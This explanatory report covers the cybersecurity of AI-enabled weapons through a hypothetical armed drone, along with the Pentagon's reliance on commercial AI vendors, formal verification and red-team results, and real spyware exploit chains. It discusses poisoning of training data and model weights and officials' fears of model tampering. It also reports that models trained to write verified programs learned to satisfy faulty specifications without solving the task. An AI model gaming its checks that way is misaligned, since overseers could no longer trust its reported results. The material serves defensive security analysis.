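# Cybersecurity of AI-enabled weapons and the record of attackers defeating software security

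## What an AI-enabled weapon is made of and who attacks it

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon, or a system that directs weapons, in which a trained model does part of the sensing, target recognition, navigation or decision support. A trained model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. AI-enabled weapons include drones that pick out vehicles in their own video and software that a headquarters uses to sort surveillance images and draw up possible targets. Cybersecurity is the work of keeping opponents from reading, altering or disabling the computers an organisation relies on.

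Intelligence services, criminals and spyware companies have repeatedly broken into software that its owners had good reason to trust, including up-to-date phones, updates from established suppliers and machines with no internet connection. Armed forces are now putting trained models into weapons, and they buy many of those models, and much of the surrounding software, from the same software industry. How far the record of past break-ins applies to weapons is debatable, and depends partly on what the weapon contains, since a drone has parts that a phone lacks, and partly on who tries to attack it.

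### An armed drone, part by part

The example throughout is a hypothetical armed drone. It has a camera, an image-recognition model, flight software and a radio link to an operator's screen. A cloud service (rented computers in a data centre) trains and updates the model.

The manufacturer's staff or a contractor first collect thousands of aerial images, draw boxes around the tanks, lorries and ambulances in them, and label each box. Training software on the cloud service then runs the model over these images many times and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output for any image. A model small enough to run on board may have several million weights. The finished weights are a file, which anyone with access can copy in moments. Nobody can predict what the model will do with a given image by reading that file, though a programmer can at least try to do this with ordinary code.

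The cloud service then packs the weights with the rest of the drone's software and sends them out as an update. In flight, the camera passes images to the model, and for each object the model returns a box, a label and a score, for instance "tank, 0.91". If the score is above a threshold, say 0.8, the flight software, which also steers the aircraft and controls the weapon, sends the marked image by radio to the operator's screen. The operator looks at the image and sends back an order to attack or leave the object alone. After the mission, the video returns to the cloud service and becomes training data for the next version.

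In this design a person approves every attack. *Examining Supply Chain Risks in Autonomous Weapon Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (Wyatt, 2023) distinguishes such semi-autonomous systems from supervised ones, in which a person can only interrupt, and fully autonomous ones, which choose and attack targets with no person involved. Wyatt points out that a system without an operator relies entirely on its manufactured components to work correctly, because nobody is there to notice if it mistakes a civilian aircraft for a military one. The operator is a security measure as well as a legal one, but only while the information on the screen is accurate.

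The drone's owner wants to protect three properties that security engineers call confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with the owner's permission can read the drone's data. The owner loses it when an opponent watches the video or copies the weights from a wreck. Integrity means that data and software stay as the owner intended. An attacker who raised the threshold in the settings file from 0.8 to 0.99 would violate it, and the drone would still fly normally but report almost nothing. Availability means that the system works when its users need it, and a jammer that drowns out the radio takes it away.

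| Part | Gain from reading it | Gain from altering it | Gain from disabling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Knowledge of which vehicles and landscapes the model covers | Errors in every later version of the model | Delay to the next version |
| Model weights | An exact copy on which to try out disguises | A drone that mislabels targets while its code is unchanged | A drone that flies without target recognition |
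| Cloud service | Data, weights and update plans for the whole fleet | False updates to every drone | No retraining and no repairs |
| Flight software | Material in which to search for flaws | Control of movement and weapon | A grounded or crashed aircraft |
| Camera | A view of what the drone's owner is watching | False pictures for the model and the operator | No target recognition, and no picture to check |
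| Radio link | Video, and often the position of drone and operator | False orders | A drone cut off from its operator |
| Operator's screen | Knowledge of what the unit is looking for | Human approval given on false information | No supervision |

An attacker gains much more from some targets than from others. Jamming one radio link stops one drone, or the few within range, for as long as the jammer runs. Control of the cloud service reaches every aircraft that takes its updates, and may go unnoticed until the day of use. Copying the model's weights also helps an attacker tamper with the system later, because they can rehearse on the copy in private. Protecting against one attack can make another easier. A drone that erases its model whenever the radio link fails keeps the weights from the enemy, but a cheap jammer can then disarm it.

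An AI-enabled weapon includes the software that assigns its targets as well as the aircraft. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, places the lethal decision in the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets, regardless of which aircraft is flying. The paper is about how to define an autonomous weapon, but the point matters just as much for defence against intruders, because a well-protected aircraft will still strike the wrong building if somebody has changed the target list before it reaches the aircraft.

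### Flaws, exploits and suppliers

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or settings that lets someone do what the owner did not mean to allow. An exploit is the input or program that takes advantage of it. Suppose the drone's flight software sets aside memory for a radio message of 200 characters but never checks the length of the incoming message. The missing check is the vulnerability, and the exploit is an overlong message whose excess spills into the memory from which the processor takes its next instruction. The flaw may do no harm for years, until someone finds it. Engineers can rule out some such flaws by mathematical proof. This is one way to build high-assurance software, which has strong, checkable evidence that it meets a stated security requirement.

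Few manufacturers write all the code in their products. The drone's flight software probably contains free libraries that volunteers maintain, drivers from the chip maker and a commercial operating system. The engineers who assemble it use tools from other companies. These people, components and tools, and the channels that deliver updates, make up the software supply chain. An attacker who cannot get into the drone directly can look for the supplier with the weakest security and attack it instead.

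AI lengthens the supply chain by adding training data, which Wyatt treats as a separate supply chain specific to AI-enabled systems. He notes that cutting a system off from outside networks does not protect it from altered training examples or from stickers that make a vision model misread an object. He also raises an older concern about hardware, that Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and China could interrupt the supply. Doing so would require no hacking but would have the same effect on availability as a cyberattack.

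### The attackers

Intelligence services such as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, China's Ministry of State Security and the US National Security Agency are the most patient attackers and can wait years for a result. They have large staffs and mostly want to read data without the owner noticing. They would take the training data, the model weights and the customer list from the drone's maker.

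Military cyber units such as US Cyber Command have comparable means but a tighter timetable. A commander wants the enemy's drones to fail at a particular time, and access that a unit gained months earlier is of little use if the manufacturer has since replaced the software. Criminal groups want money. A gang that encrypts the manufacturer's files for ransom stops deliveries, even if it does not know or care that the firm makes weapons.

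Commercial spyware firms, the best known of which is the Israeli company NSO Group, find or buy flaws in phones and sell governments a finished product that exploits them, leaving the governments to choose the targets. A government whose own services lack the skill to break into phones could use such a product on those of the engineers who build the drone or the officers who fly it. Hacktivists attack for a political cause and want attention. Most have modest means, and they flood websites with traffic or publish stolen documents. Those documents can still help an enemy if they include, for example, a drone maker's parts list.

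All but the spyware firms appear in recent accounts of attacks on the arms industry. *Threats to the defense industrial base*, a February 2026 report from Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes a constant stream of operations by state-sponsored and criminal groups against defence companies. The Hacker News (2026), summarising the same findings, also lists hacktivists and sets out four patterns: attackers target organisations whose technology is in use in the Russia-Ukraine war; North Korean and Iranian groups approach employees and abuse the hiring process; groups with links to China enter through edge devices, the equipment where a company's network meets the internet; and breaches at manufacturers put the supply chain at risk. Page (2026) highlights Google's finding that spies are taking a growing interest in firms that develop new battlefield technology, a description that fits the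 drone's maker. These accounts all rely on Google, which sells security services and sees some networks much better than others. They are good evidence that such attacks happen, but weaker evidence of how often each kind of attacker succeeds.

State and nonstate attackers are often hard to tell apart. Documents leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a private Chinese company, showed that it broke into foreign networks and sold what it obtained to Chinese security agencies. North Korean operatives take remote jobs under false names, and the same person may earn wages for the government and give its spies access to the employer's systems. In 2024 the security firm Mandiant linked a supposedly independent group of Russian hacktivists to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. An attacker's capabilities are usually a better guide for the drone's defenders than its claimed identity.

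Even the ranking of attackers by resources may not last. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that attackers had moved from first experiments with generative models to using them on an industrial scale, including to exploit vulnerabilities. If that continues, smaller groups will be able to do work that once took a large staff.

### Military dependence on commercial software and AI

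The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) is the best-documented case of dependence on outside firms. Its flagship AI project, Maven, began in 2017 and automatically detects and identifies objects in imagery and video. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the audit office of the US Congress, the department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The uses that the auditors examined included automatic target recognition. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says contracts with AI companies have grown exponentially since Maven began, led by Palantir, which analyses data, and Anduril, which builds autonomous systems.

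Anduril makes its products for armed forces, but the military has more recently come to depend on large language models, which their makers built for office workers, programmers and the general public. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told an audience in April that autonomous weapons would be a "key and essential part of everything we do" and that the military had to become "early adopters" of language models, according to Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026).

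In the strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his AI office to arrange with vendors for their latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He also told officials to remove whatever slows down testing, certification and authorizations to operate (the formal decisions to accept a system's security risk), and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Thirty days is a short time to examine a model whose weights nobody can interpret, but waiting longer leaves the forces using an old version with known flaws. Part of Caine's complaint about contracts, in The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare*, is that the government's buying rules suit fixed hardware, while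 software needs security updates all the time.

A dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, showed Pentagon officials how dependent they had become on it. After the US raid on Venezuela in early January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic has called the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access to Claude, which was then the only model authorized for classified work. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, feared that the software might go down or refuse a request in the middle of an operation, and that a rogue developer might "poison the model". The first fear concerns availability and the second integrity, and both are about people inside the supply chain rather than foreign hackers.

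After Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the administration labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered agencies to stop using its products. The company sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the measures. Ma reported that the military meanwhile kept using Claude in the war with Iran, where AI was helping to identify potential targets. That puts a general-purpose commercial model inside a system that directs weapons. In October, the opinion article *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cited press reports that the Pentagon was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

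The Pentagon has responded by signing up more vendors. In Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026), Michael promised that the department would not be "single-threaded" again. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* names eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements are all for networks that carry secret or more highly classified data, though Breaking Defense (2026) reported that some companies were still settling the details. By then, over 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the department's own AI portal. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that two more commercial chatbots joined Google's there in August. With several vendors, the department can survive the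 loss of one, provided that the models are interchangeable. But it also has to worry about the staff, servers and update channels of several companies instead of one.

It is unclear whether anyone would notice a compromised model. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports some of the answers from a survey by congressional auditors of ten officials, each responsible for a weapon or tool with AI in it. Six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use. That finding is not very alarming, because the sample is small and a risk that a team has found is better than one it has missed. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, which is more troubling because an alteration to a model may be detectable only from how the model behaves in the field.

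Ukraine, which is at war, depends even more heavily on foreign commercial technology. Page's outlet, Resilience Media, has reported that OpenAI gives Ukraine free access to its cyber-defence programme, Daybreak. Ukrainian units at the front send orders and drone video over Starlink, the satellite internet service that SpaceX sells to households and businesses. On 24 July 2025 a fault in SpaceX's own software took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that the service had failed along the entire front.

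## High assurance: what is proved and what is assumed

Most commercial software that armed forces now depend on has defences, but nobody has proved that those defences work. High-assurance software is much rarer, but it offers the best hope of building a weapon that an intruder cannot take over.

### A claim, its evidence and its assumptions

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, defines high assurance on its *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems* programme page as functionally correct and satisfying appropriate safety and security properties. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) instead defines assurance as the customer's confidence that a product will behave correctly in all circumstances and resist attack. Neither definition is quite enough. A customer can be confident in a faulty program, and every program will fail in some circumstances, such as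 when its processor breaks.

High assurance can be described more exactly as a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumptions under which the evidence holds. For the armed drone, one claim might be that the radio process (a running program with its own share of the computer's memory) cannot write to flight-control memory. The evidence could be a mathematical proof about the operating system, and one assumption would be that the processor enforces memory limits as its manual describes. "The drone is secure" is not a claim in this sense because it doesn't specify any behaviour that someone could check.

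Hardened software has strong defences but no proof that they hold, which distinguishes it from high-assurance software, though much writing on security treats the two as the same. The maker of a modern phone confines each app to its own area, tests the code with random inputs to find crashes, and releases fixes when someone reports a flaw. These measures make break-ins harder, but the customer learns only that the testers have found nothing more so far. The later discovery of a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before the maker has a fix, is consistent with everything the maker demonstrated. A proof covers every possible input, so an attacker can defeat verified software only through a false assumption, a claim that left out something important, or a mistake in the tools that checked the proof.

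One product can contain both verified and hardened software. The Firefox browser and the Linux operating system include cryptographic code that researchers from Microsoft and the French institute INRIA helped to verify, according to the National Academies. Most of the code around it has no such proof, so the browser as a whole is still hardened software.

### Proving one property of the drone

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification under stated assumptions. The aircraft's radio process handles whatever arrives over the air, including an overlong message that spills into neighbouring memory, so the designers have to expect that an attacker will one day control it. They want the aircraft to fly properly even then. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps processes apart by controlling what memory each one may use.

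Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) describes verification in four steps, which fit the drone well. Engineers first model the program's surroundings. The drone's memory is divided into numbered blocks called pages, and the kernel keeps a list of the pages each process may write to. The radio process's list is W, and the set of pages reserved for flight control is F. The engineers assume that the chip blocks a process from writing to any page not on its list.

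Next they write the specification, which requires that W and F share no page in any state the system can reach (W ∩ F = ∅).

They then build a model of the kernel that includes every operation that can change W. Suppose there are three: the kernel can add an unreserved page to a process's list, remove a page from a list, or let one process share a page with another.

The last step is to prove the property by induction. The engineers show that W and F have no common page when the drone starts, and then check whether any operation can change this. Removing a page only makes W shorter. Adding an unreserved page is harmless, because such a page is not in F. The proof fails for sharing, because a faulty flight-control process could share one of its own pages with the radio process. The engineers must therefore change the design, for instance by programming the kernel to reject any request to share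 a page in F. After that change, all three operations preserve the property, so it holds after any number of them in any order.

All of this concerns a model, and the actual code might behave differently. Engineers therefore prove refinement, which means that every behaviour of the code is also a behaviour of the model. Since the model has no behaviour in which the radio process writes to F, the code has none either. A computer checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the engineers' reasoning. Ordinary testing cannot give the same result, because a program with 30 yes-or-no decisions in a row has more than a billion possible paths and each test follows only one.

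The property is narrow, however, because the radio process still has to pass orders to flight control, and an attacker who controls that process can pass on a false order. The engineers also could not prove in the same way that the image-recognition model labels tanks correctly, because nobody can write down exactly what a tank looks like in every picture.

### The seL4 kernel and its trusted computing base

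In 2009, researchers at NICTA in Australia presented seL4, a real kernel with this kind of proof. The drone's property is one case of the integrity that seL4 enforces, which the project defines as "no write without authority". Confidentiality applies the same rule to reading.

The proof is far longer than the program. The National Academies count about 10,000 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof in the first release, and the proof has since grown to well over a million lines. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives the team's own estimate that design and programming took two person-years, the proof eleven and the tools another nine. The kernel is still fast. Passing a message from one process to another took 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 in a similar kernel without a proof.

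The best outside test of whether such proofs keep bugs out in practice concerns a different program, CompCert. It is a verified compiler; a compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor. Researchers used a tool called Csmith to generate random programs, ran them through CompCert and several ordinary compilers, and looked for differences in the results. They reported 325 bugs across all the compilers. Fisher and colleagues explain that the handful in CompCert lay in a part its developer had not yet verified and in the model of the hardware. The researchers spent about six years of processor time trying to make the verified part produce wrong code and failed. According to the National Academies, nobody had found a bug in CompCert's verified parts by 2025.

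CompCert's unverified parts, where these errors occurred, belong to its trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, software and keys that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. "Trusted" means only that the claim depends on them, whether or not they deserve trust. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is an unusually frank list of such dependencies. The left-hand column below comes from that list, and the right-hand column applies it to the drone.

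| What the proof takes for granted | What could happen on the drone if it is false |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it | An altered processor lets the radio process write outside its own pages |
| About 340 lines of low-level code are correct (on ARM processors) | The kernel sets up the chip's memory protection wrongly |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | The drone starts with flight-control pages already on the radio process's list |
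| No device with direct access to memory misbehaves | A hostile radio or camera chip overwrites flight-control memory by itself |
| Secrets leak only through the channels in the model (for confidentiality only) | One process works out another's key from how long its calculations take |

The assumption about direct memory access is the most awkward of these for a drone. Many devices save time by writing data directly to memory, bypassing the processor. An attacker who controls the radio chip can do damage this way even if the claim about the radio process is true. seL4's developers therefore advise designers to verify the drivers for such devices as well.

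They also argue that a list of assumptions is not a weakness, because a reviewer can concentrate on a few hundred lines of code and some specific questions about the hardware instead of examining many thousands of lines. This is a good argument for the kernel. But the drone's trusted computing base also includes the settings that determine which process may use which memory, and the kernel will enforce those settings even if they are wrong.

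### Red teams against a verified drone and helicopter

The strongest evidence that verification protects military vehicles comes from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a DARPA programme that ended in 2017. DARPA paid some teams to rebuild the software of several vehicles and paid a red team, led by Draper Laboratory, to break into them. The vehicles included two aircraft, a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

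Fisher and colleagues report that the red team had the source code and design documents, and six weeks for each of the aircraft rounds described. Physical attacks were not allowed, and everyone assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Before the engineers changed anything, the red team took over the quadcopter in flight. It made the aircraft ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer, and then sent its own commands.

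After 16 months, the engineers returned a quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They had proved that the code was free of memory errors like the one in the drone's radio software, and that it discarded every message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. They had also proved that any genuine message that reached the aircraft would eventually have its effect on the motors, though a jammer could still stop messages from arriving. The red team spent its six weeks attacking this version and did not break in.

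The next round came closer to an AI-enabled weapon. The engineers put seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer and divided it into two compartments. One held the verified code, including everything that communicated with the ground. The other ran Linux and an unverified vision program that used the camera. Boeing set up the helicopter in a similar way. The red team tried to break in remotely, and was also given full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, as if it had already broken in. It could run any code there, but in six weeks it neither got out of the compartment nor disrupted the operation of either aircraft. During one test flight, it launched an attack from inside the quadcopter that wiped out the vision program, but the aircraft kept flying.

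This result is impressive for flight safety but limited for an armed drone, whose target-recognition model would probably sit in the same compartment as that vision program. An attacker who broke into that compartment could not crash the aircraft but could relabel an ambulance as a tank. The kernel would deliver the false label to the operator's screen without violating any property the engineers had proved.

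In the final phase, the engineers added a high-assurance geofence, a check that overrides other software to keep an aircraft inside a set area. Fisher and colleagues report that neither malware from a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera with malware already installed could send the helicopter outside its area. Draper Laboratory credits the engineers with an "unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but reports that vulnerabilities remained in the final systems. The testers violated the geofence on one air platform and found a way to crash a ground vehicle into obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking poorly. In both cases, the designers had specified a property that did not match what they wanted.

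Draper Laboratory also found weaknesses in communications and in the way people used the verification tools. DARPA had left many aspects of communications out of the programme, and non-experts sometimes believed the tools provided stronger guarantees than they did. These findings are consistent with the successful demonstrations, which tested two particular attacks, whereas the red team was free to look for others.

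For a weapon, the biggest gap in HACMS is that it excluded physical attacks. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because they can hit many vehicles at once. That is a sensible priority for a fleet, but enemy soldiers pick up crashed drones and can take their time studying the chips. The testers also had only six weeks, while an intelligence service might spend years, but they started with complete source code and administrator rights, which few intelligence services have at the outset.

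### Errors around the proof

Whereas HACMS tested vehicles from the outside, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined the inside of verified software to find where errors remained. A distributed system keeps the same data on several computers so that the service keeps running if one of them fails. A military unit might use one to share a target list between vehicles. The computers agree on the current data by following a set of rules called a protocol, and such protocols are notoriously hard to implement correctly.

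Researchers studied three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, by reading the code and testing how the programs handled duplicated messages, lost messages and failed disk operations. In more than eight months of searching, they found 16 bugs but none in the verified protocols, even though they looked specifically for protocol errors.

Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, a thin layer of mostly unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, and where the proofs' assumptions failed. Chapar's developers assumed a reliable network but sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Verdi's server separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not check for these characters inside a user's text, so a user could hide a second command inside the first and the server would carry out both. The proof covered what the server did with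 a command after receiving it, not whether the command was genuine.

Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The program did filter out duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and that their definition of correctness did not include exactly-once execution. If a drone's radio protocol had such a specification, a verified program could release two weapons when the network duplicated a single order from the operator.

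The other three bugs were in the verification tools, so they could undermine the evidence that the software was correct. The worst one affected IronFleet. If the program that searches for proofs crashed, another tool misread its output and reported that the software had passed. Any program would then have passed, even an obviously incorrect one. The error was in an auxiliary tool rather than in the logic of the proofs, so it was easy to fix once somebody noticed it.

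These three systems were research prototypes, and they are too few to support a general error rate. The researchers also looked at a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in wide use and found 12 errors in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. The locations of the errors still show that verification protected the protocols, which programmers usually get wrong. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its shim layer. An attacker who knew all this would start at the interfaces between the verified code and the rest of the system.

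### Certified chips

Many buyers cannot judge a proof for themselves, and many products have none, so buyers rely on independent evaluation. The best-known international scheme is the Common Criteria. The manufacturer states what the product protects and under what conditions. An accredited laboratory examines the design and tries to break the product, and a public body issues the certificate. The score for resistance to attack runs from 1 to 5. Ordinary operating systems and network equipment also hold certificates at lower levels, so a certificate alone does not make a product high-assurance.

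The highest levels are common among secure elements, small chips that create and store secret keys. Bank cards, identity cards and many cars contain them, and the drone might use one to prove its identity to the operator's station. Roche (2024) explains in *EUCLEAK* that manufacturers keep these chips simple so that there is less to attack and examine, and that a secure element has to protect its secrets even when an attacker has physical possession of it. Evaluation at this level is so slow that manufacturers end up selling chips that look outdated.

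Roche nevertheless found a way to extract a secret key from secure elements made by Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers. The chip signs messages to prove its identity. It draws a fresh random number for each signature, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the long-term key. One step in Infineon's calculation took slightly longer for some numbers than for others. Roche measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions during signing and used the timing they revealed to work out the key. He demonstrated this on a YubiKey, a small device used to log in to accounts, and could use the key to make a working copy of the device.

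The attack needs expensive equipment, skill and a few minutes with the device, followed by about a day of calculation. In 2021, Roche's company, NinjaLab, reported a similar attack on another manufacturer's older chip that took about ten hours of access. Roche estimated that the Infineon flaw went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. Kondziela (2025) writes in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* that Infineon quickly fixed the flaw and that YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are not vulnerable.

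In EUCLEAK, the evidence failed because the evaluators missed the leak. The chip was supposed to protect its key even from someone who had the chip on a laboratory bench, so the attack did not violate any reasonable assumption. A proof that the calculation always gave the right answer would not have exposed the leak either, because the answer was right and only the timing revealed the key. The National Academies similarly note that a program for RSA, a widely used encryption method, may be provably correct and still reveal its key through timing.

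Roche lists ROCA, an earlier attack made public in 2017, among the most important that independent researchers had found in this class of thoroughly evaluated products. The evaluation failed here too, since the accredited laboratories had not caught the weakness.

The danger is small for most YubiKey owners, and Roche advises them to keep using the device because it still protects them from fake login pages. The danger is greater for drones, because they are routinely lost over enemy territory and an enemy with a wreck has the physical access that the attack requires. If every drone in the fleet held the same key, an enemy could use one wreck to impersonate them all. With a separate key for each drone, the owner could cancel a missing drone's key without affecting the others.

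### How much of a weapon engineers can verify

The verified part of a weapon will probably remain small. Fisher and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever verify all software completely, and recommend verifying the parts that everything else depends on, such as kernels, compilers and cryptography. They cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts worldwide. The National Academies suggest that the largest formally proven system may be iFACTS, which helps British air traffic controllers and has 250,000 lines of code. Its designers made the proofs manageable by accepting strict limits, including a fixed maximum number of aircraft.

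Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. In 2024 Amazon replaced the program that decides who may use which of its cloud services with a verified one, which handles over a billion requests a second and runs three times as fast as its predecessor. Language models may help too, because a computer can check their proofs and reject the bad ones. In the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write verified programs and raised their score from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent. But many of the gains came from models learning to satisfy badly written specifications without solving the intended problem. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and changed the training method, the score on the remaining ones rose from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent. A contractor whose payment depended on delivering "verified" drone software would have a similar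 incentive to keep the specification weak.

The design that HACMS tested also suits the Pentagon's wish to receive new AI models within 30 days of their release. Nobody could verify a whole weapon that quickly, but engineers could keep a verified kernel and flight system for years and replace the model in its compartment as often as they liked. They would then know that a bad model could not override the flight controls, though they would have no proof that it recognised the right targets.

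Researchers and paid testers, not hostile attackers, found the flaws in HACMS, the three distributed systems and the certified chips. Their findings are weak evidence of how verified software would fare in a war, where an opponent would have little reason to attack the verified code. An attacker trying to ground a fleet of drones running seL4 would do better to target the Linux compartment, the supplier's update server or the operator's phone, which all run software that is at best hardened, not verified.

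## Unknown flaws in hardened software

The operator's phone is probably better defended than the update server or the Linux compartment. Phone makers employ large security teams, release fixes every few weeks and pay outsiders who report flaws. Attackers have still used zero-days to take over fully updated iPhones by sending them a message, and to break into file servers and firewalls that governments relied on.

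### Zero-days and exploit chains

The term "zero-day" refers to the number of days the maker has had to repair the flaw. Once the maker releases a fix, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, and only devices without the fix remain vulnerable. Until then, even the newest version of the software contains the flaw, so a device's owner can only try to limit the damage or notice the intruder.

Zero-days are scarce, and attackers risk losing one each time they use it, since somebody may capture the exploit and send it to the maker. Known flaws are easier to exploit because an attacker can find the mistake by comparing the program before and after the update that fixed it.

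One flaw is rarely enough to take over a modern phone. Suppose an attacker sends a picture that exploits a mistake in the code for displaying images. The attacker now controls that code, but it runs in a sandbox, a compartment from which it cannot read messages or switch on the microphone. To escape the sandbox, the attacker needs a second flaw, perhaps in the kernel. On recent iPhones, the chip protects some memory even from a compromised kernel, so the attacker needs a third. An exploit chain is a series of exploits in which each provides the access needed for the next.

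If a team had a one in five chance of finding a usable flaw in each of four layers, and these chances were independent, its chance of defeating all four would be 0.2⁴, or about 1 in 600. The real chance is higher, because a team that can defeat one layer is probably good enough to defeat the next, and it can buy flaws that it cannot find itself. Layers also let the maker break a whole chain of flaws by repairing any one of them.

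### FORCEDENTRY

In March 2021 Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital spying, examined a Saudi activist's iPhone and found Pegasus, NSO Group's spyware. *FORCEDENTRY* (Marczak, Scott-Railton et al., 2021) reports that a later look at the phone's backup turned up files disguised as GIFs, which exploited a zero-day in Apple's image software. The attack was zero-click, meaning the activist did not have to open the files for the phone to process them.

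Citizen Lab sent the files to Apple on 7 September, and Apple released a fix six days later. By then, NSO's customers had probably been using the exploit for at least seven months. The researchers had held a backup containing the evidence for almost six of those months.

FORCEDENTRY got past BlastDoor, a defence Apple had introduced in iOS 14. SecurityWeek (2021) describes BlastDoor as a tightly sandboxed service that opens untrusted message content in order to block zero-click attacks. Marczak and colleagues suspect that BlastDoor stopped NSO's previous exploit and that NSO developed FORCEDENTRY in response. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's zero-day research team Project Zero, found that an older part of the messaging software handled GIFs before they reached BlastDoor. That older software also accepted files named as GIFs that were in any of more than 20 other image formats, including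 one designed for office scanners in the late 1990s. Apple has since moved this processing inside BlastDoor.

A sandbox only protects against data that passes through it, so the designers of an armed drone would have to find every program that handles incoming data, including minor ones that only make a thumbnail or write a log entry.

Security Affairs' *New zero-click exploit used to target Bahraini activists’ iPhones with NSO spyware* reports that Citizen Lab identified nine Bahraini activists whom NSO's government customers hacked between June 2020 and February 2021, some of them with FORCEDENTRY. Pegasus also infected the iPhones of 11 US State Department employees in Uganda, according to *NSO Group spyware used to hack State Department employees* (Suderman, Tucker and Bajak, 2021). Nobody has publicly identified the customer responsible. Engadget's *NSO spyware was reportedly used to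 target iPhones of US State Department* notes that these hacks took place before Apple's fix, so the attackers could have used FORCEDENTRY, but the timing does not prove that they did.

On the day it announced a lawsuit against NSO, Apple said it would notify the "small number" of users whom FORCEDENTRY might have targeted (Threatpost, 2021). The number was small because customers picked individuals, so it is a poor measure of how many phones they could have infected. Suderman and colleagues put the number of NSO's customers at 60, in more than 35 countries. Beer and Groß concluded that the company's capabilities rivalled those that only a handful of states were previously thought to have.

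### Operation Triangulation and the Coruna kit

Operation Triangulation went unnoticed for much longer. Kaspersky, a Moscow security company, discovered it in 2023 because its employees were among the victims, and noticed it only by monitoring its office Wi-Fi. Kaspersky's *Operation Triangulation* describes an invisible iMessage that started a chain of four zero-days, after which the attackers' software removed its traces from the phone. According to the findings quoted by Schneier (2023) in *Operation Triangulation*, the oldest traces dated from 2019 and the campaign was still under way in June 2023.

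The attackers defeated a protection built into the iPhone's chip. Schneier explains in *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days* that an attacker who controls the kernel has full control of most other devices. Apple's chip is supposed to protect certain memory even then. The attackers bypassed this protection with a hardware feature that Apple had not publicly documented. Kaspersky (2023) suggests that the feature was meant for testing or debugging. How the attackers learned about it is still unknown.

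An undocumented hardware feature could also put a verified drone at risk, because it could make the seL4 proof's assumption about hardware false even if every line of the kernel were correct. A drone maker that buys a commercial chip has no reliable way to discover everything the chip can do.

It is unclear who was responsible or how many phones they infected. Kaspersky (2026) says the attackers targeted dozens of its employees. Russia's security service, the FSB, claimed that US intelligence had hacked thousands of iPhones, including those of foreign diplomats in Russia, and that Apple had cooperated. According to Axios' *Russia accuses U.S. of hacking thousands of iPhones* (2023), the US National Security Agency declined to comment, and Apple said it had never worked with any government to put a backdoor into its products. The FSB is not a neutral source on American spying, and Kaspersky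 did not name a culprit in its first report.

New evidence came in March 2026 from Coruna, a collection of iPhone exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) counts 23 exploits in it, which form five complete chains. Five of the exploits attack the browser engine, each on a different range of iOS versions, so when Apple fixed one flaw, Coruna's users could still attack many older phones through another. Two of the exploits use flaws that were also used in Operation Triangulation. Kaspersky then compared the code and concluded that Coruna was an updated version of the Triangulation framework and that the same author had written the kernel exploits for both.

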